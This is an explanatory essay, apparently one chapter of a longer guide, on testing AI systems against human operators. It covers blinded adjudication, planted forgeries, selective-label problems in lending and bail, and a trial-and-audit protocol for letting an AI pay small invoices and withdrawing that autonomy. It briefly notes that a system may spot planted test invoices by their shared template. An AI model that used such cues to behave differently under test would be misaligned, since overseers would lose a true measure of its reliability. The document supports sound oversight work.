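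In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people reviewed an AI system's work whether or not it had matched the operator's. The system graded calculus quizzes at the University of California, Irvine, alongside teaching assistants. Its score was within one point of the assistant's on 68% to 86% of answers, depending on the quiz. Reviewers then checked 3,851 of its evaluations, including the written feedback, and judged 10.67% of them incorrect, although their own scores were within one point of the system's more than 90% of the time. One point can be a large difference, since one sample question was worth only three.

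Apart from misreading handwriting, the system commonly took marks off for valid methods that the marking scheme didn't list, and was too generous to answers that followed familiar steps with faulty reasoning. A hurried teaching assistant could easily be too generous in the same way. But the 10.67% covers matches and mismatches together, so it isn't an estimate of shared error. It may also be too low, because the reviewers saw the system's evaluations and used its marking scheme. An accounts auditor should therefore work from the delivery notes and bank records without seeing what the clerk or the system decided.

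### Blind decisions and blind adjudication

The clerk should also work without seeing the system's answers, which takes little extra effort during a trial. Agreement then can't come from the clerk accepting those answers, but it could still come from the system imitating the clerk or from both making the same mistakes.

The adjudicator, who settles disagreements, needs the same protection. An adjudicator who knows which answer is the clerk's may side with a trusted colleague, or with software that the company has already bought. The manager can put both answers in the same format, remove the names and show them in random order. To test the blinding, the manager can ask the adjudicator to guess which answer came from the system. If the blinding works, only about half the guesses should be right. The comparison of Doctronic's notes with clinicians' notes would have failed this test, because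 the physician who judged them could easily recognise the AI's style.

Showing the adjudicator no answers is safer still. The adjudicator then decides each invoice from the evidence, and the manager mixes in invoices on which the answers matched, so the adjudicator can't assume that every invoice is disputed.

A verdict can remain doubtful even when the graders are blinded. In the Polish study, three graders read each patient's images without seeing the AI's output or one another's grades. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two judges, was only 0.44 in one group and 0.54 in the other. A majority vote hides such splits, so the manager should record them and treat a divided verdict as weaker evidence against either side.

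### Planted cases

The evaluator knows the right answer to a planted case because they made it. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes how crime laboratories test examiners with fake evidence whose correct classification is known. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports on such a programme at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which covers work from drug analysis to fingerprints. Before planting anything, the laboratory studied how evidence normally reaches each section, so that the mock cases would resemble real ones.

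*Blind testing in firearms* explains why the resemblance matters. In an ordinary proficiency test, analysts know they are being tested, and the packaging and paperwork differ from those of real cases. As a result, they may behave differently, and their accuracy may look better than it is. Anthropic's 1,053 testers also knew they were being evaluated.

A planted invoice should therefore arrive through the usual channel, with a believable order number and a supplier the company might use. Someone also has to make sure that no money leaves the company if the clerk approves it. The system may notice clues that a person wouldn't, such as planted invoices that all come from the same template.

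Planted cases should also be about as rare as real ones. If one invoice in five is forged, the clerk will soon read more carefully than usual. But at one in 100, the clerk has to process 6,000 invoices to meet 60 forgeries. The system doesn't get tired or suspicious in this way, so the manager can test it on all 60 in an afternoon, giving it each invoice separately. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so each invoice needs more than one attempt. Angelidis and colleagues propose running every benchmark task five times. They also propose including tasks that the available data can't answer, to see whether an agent will decline. In accounts, such a task might be an invoice with no delivery record, which the system should hold.

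If the system holds all 60 forgeries, it probably misses fewer than 5% of forgeries *like those*. Planted cases show whether the clerk approves by reflex. They also reveal errors that the clerk and the system share, but only the kinds that someone thought to plant. Old frauds that the company discovered only after paying are good models for planted cases, because they have already fooled somebody.

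### Following outcomes

The manager can also wait and see what happens. If a supplier complains that its money never arrived, the company has paid the wrong account, even if the clerk and the system agreed on the payment. This costs less than an audit, but it is slow, and a lack of complaints doesn't prove that a payment was right.

Some outcomes also stay unknown no matter how long the evaluator waits. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail decisions. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody can learn whether that person would have returned for trial. An operator's choices likewise determine which outcomes become known, so the cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample.

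*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem, which D'Amour met while consulting for a company that made small loans. Suppose that loan officers and an AI system judge 1,000 applications separately, and only the officers' decisions take effect.

| | AI would approve | AI would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer approved** | 660, of whom 50 defaulted | 40, of whom 25 defaulted |
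| **Officer refused** | 30, outcome unknown | 270, outcome unknown |

The AI and the loan officers agree on 930 applications, or 93%. Repayment records show that both were wrong about 50 of the loans they both approved. There are no such records for the 270 applications that both refused, and any number of those applicants could have been good borrowers. Of the 40 loans that only the officers approved, the AI was right about 25 and wrong about 15, so it made ten more correct decisions than the officers did. The 30 that only the AI would have approved could all have repaid or all have defaulted. Overall, the AI may therefore have made anywhere from 20 fewer to 40 more correct decisions than the officers.

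That range is 60 decisions wide, twice the number of applications that the officers refused and the AI would have approved. D'Amour derives the same result in general form from work by Ben-Michael and colleagues. With false approvals and false refusals counted equally,

width of the range = 2 × (share that the operator refused and the AI would approve)

Higher agreement therefore narrows the *comparison* with the officers, but the 270 joint refusals still leave the AI's own accuracy uncertain.

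Differences between operators can supply part of the missing evidence. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) studied bail decisions in New York City, where some judges release more defendants than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. The outcomes of the lenient judge's 90 are known, so a researcher can have an algorithm pick the ten with the highest predicted risk and treat them as jailed. If fewer of the remaining 80 missed their court dates than of the strict judge's 80, the algorithm chose whom to jail better than the strict judge did. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that an algorithm could reduce crime without jailing more people.

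This comparison works only if the judges receive similar defendants. It can test an algorithm that is stricter than the lenient judge, but not one that would release people whom every judge jails. A judge may also jail someone for a reason that the measured outcome doesn't cover, such as protecting a witness.

A randomised trial can narrow the range further. A lender could randomly assign applications to officers with or without AI advice, while people still make every decision. The two groups of officers will approve somewhat different applicants, so the lender can combine repayments seen in one group with defaults seen in the other. D'Amour explains that this sets tighter limits on how the AI could perform alone than either group's data would. The method assumes that an applicant's repayment depends on whether the loan was granted, not on who or what made the decision.

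Invoice decisions are easier to check than bail decisions because the company can often investigate an invoice without paying it. An auditor can phone the supplier about a held invoice and find out whether the company owes the money. The manager should include held invoices in every audit, since complaints and bank records mostly reveal mistakes in paid invoices.

### A protocol for small invoices

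Suppose the manager wants the system to pay invoices under $2,000 from existing suppliers, and nothing else. The numbers here are examples, and a company would set its own based on what it can afford to lose.

The manager first writes down the conditions for a correct payment: the company ordered the goods, received them and hasn't already paid for them, and the account belongs to the supplier. The auditor reports to someone outside the department and doesn't show the developers the audited cases. The trial then has three parts.

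1. The clerk and the system decide 1,000 consecutive invoices separately, and the clerk's decisions stand.
2. The auditor receives 300 randomly chosen matches and every disagreement in one shuffled pile, without either side's answers, and establishes what the company owed.
3. The auditor tests the system on 60 planted invoices, including duplicates, false bank accounts and bills for goods that never arrived. The system decides each one five times, and paying it even once counts as a miss.

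Suppose the clerk and the system match on 970 of 1,000 invoices. The auditor finds no errors in a sample of 300 matches, so there are probably no more than ten among all 970. The system is right in 18 of the 30 disagreements and wrong in 12, so its error rate on these invoices is probably at most about 2.2%. The clerk's is probably at most about 2.8%. If the auditor had instead found six errors in the sample, the estimate would be 19 shared errors among the 970 matches, and about 3.1% of the system's decisions would be wrong. Agreement is 97% in both cases, but with an error limit of 2.5%, the manager would grant autonomy in the first and refuse it in the second.

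The rule for planted invoices needs some tolerance, because a system that misses 1% of them would hold all 60 only 55% of the time. If the manager allows one miss, that system passes 88% of the time, but the trial then rules out only miss rates above about 8%. The manager might allow one missed duplicate but no payment to a false account.

If the system passes, it may pay invoices of this type alone, up to a daily limit. The checks continue on a smaller scale.

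| Continuing check | Result that withdraws autonomy |
|---|---|
| The auditor traces 50 random payments a month | Three or more wrong payments in the latest 300 |
| The auditor traces 10 random held invoices a month | Six or more wrongly held in the latest 60 |
| The auditor plants five new bad invoices a month | One payment to a false account, or two misses of any kind in six months |
| The clerk decides a random 5% of invoices blind | The auditor finds that the system made most of the mistakes behind a fall in agreement |
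| The department checks supplier statements after 90 days | Losses above $2,000 in a quarter |
| The manager logs changes to the system and the mix of invoices | A new model version, or twice the usual share of hard invoices |

Under the first rule, a system that makes 2% of its payments wrongly has a 94% chance of losing its autonomy in any batch of 300. The chance is 2% for a system with an error rate of 0.2%, and 58% for one with an error rate of 1%, so a system close to the limit may continue for some time before the audit catches it.

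A fall in agreement leads to an audit before any withdrawal of autonomy, because the clerk's decisions may have got worse, not the system's. Angelidis and colleagues are stricter about disaster maps, and would revoke an agent's autonomy "on any drift". That may suit disaster mapping, where one wrong map can send rescuers to the wrong place, but it would often interrupt the payment of small bills unnecessarily.

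Auditing the 330 invoices in the trial takes about 110 hours, and the checks on real invoices take about 20 hours a month. If the clerk spends only 15 hours a month on these invoices, the company would do better to leave them with the clerk. If the company does grant autonomy, it needs someone who can take the invoices back at short notice. The clerk's blind 5% keeps that person in practice. A system that loses its autonomy has to repeat the whole trial on new invoices.
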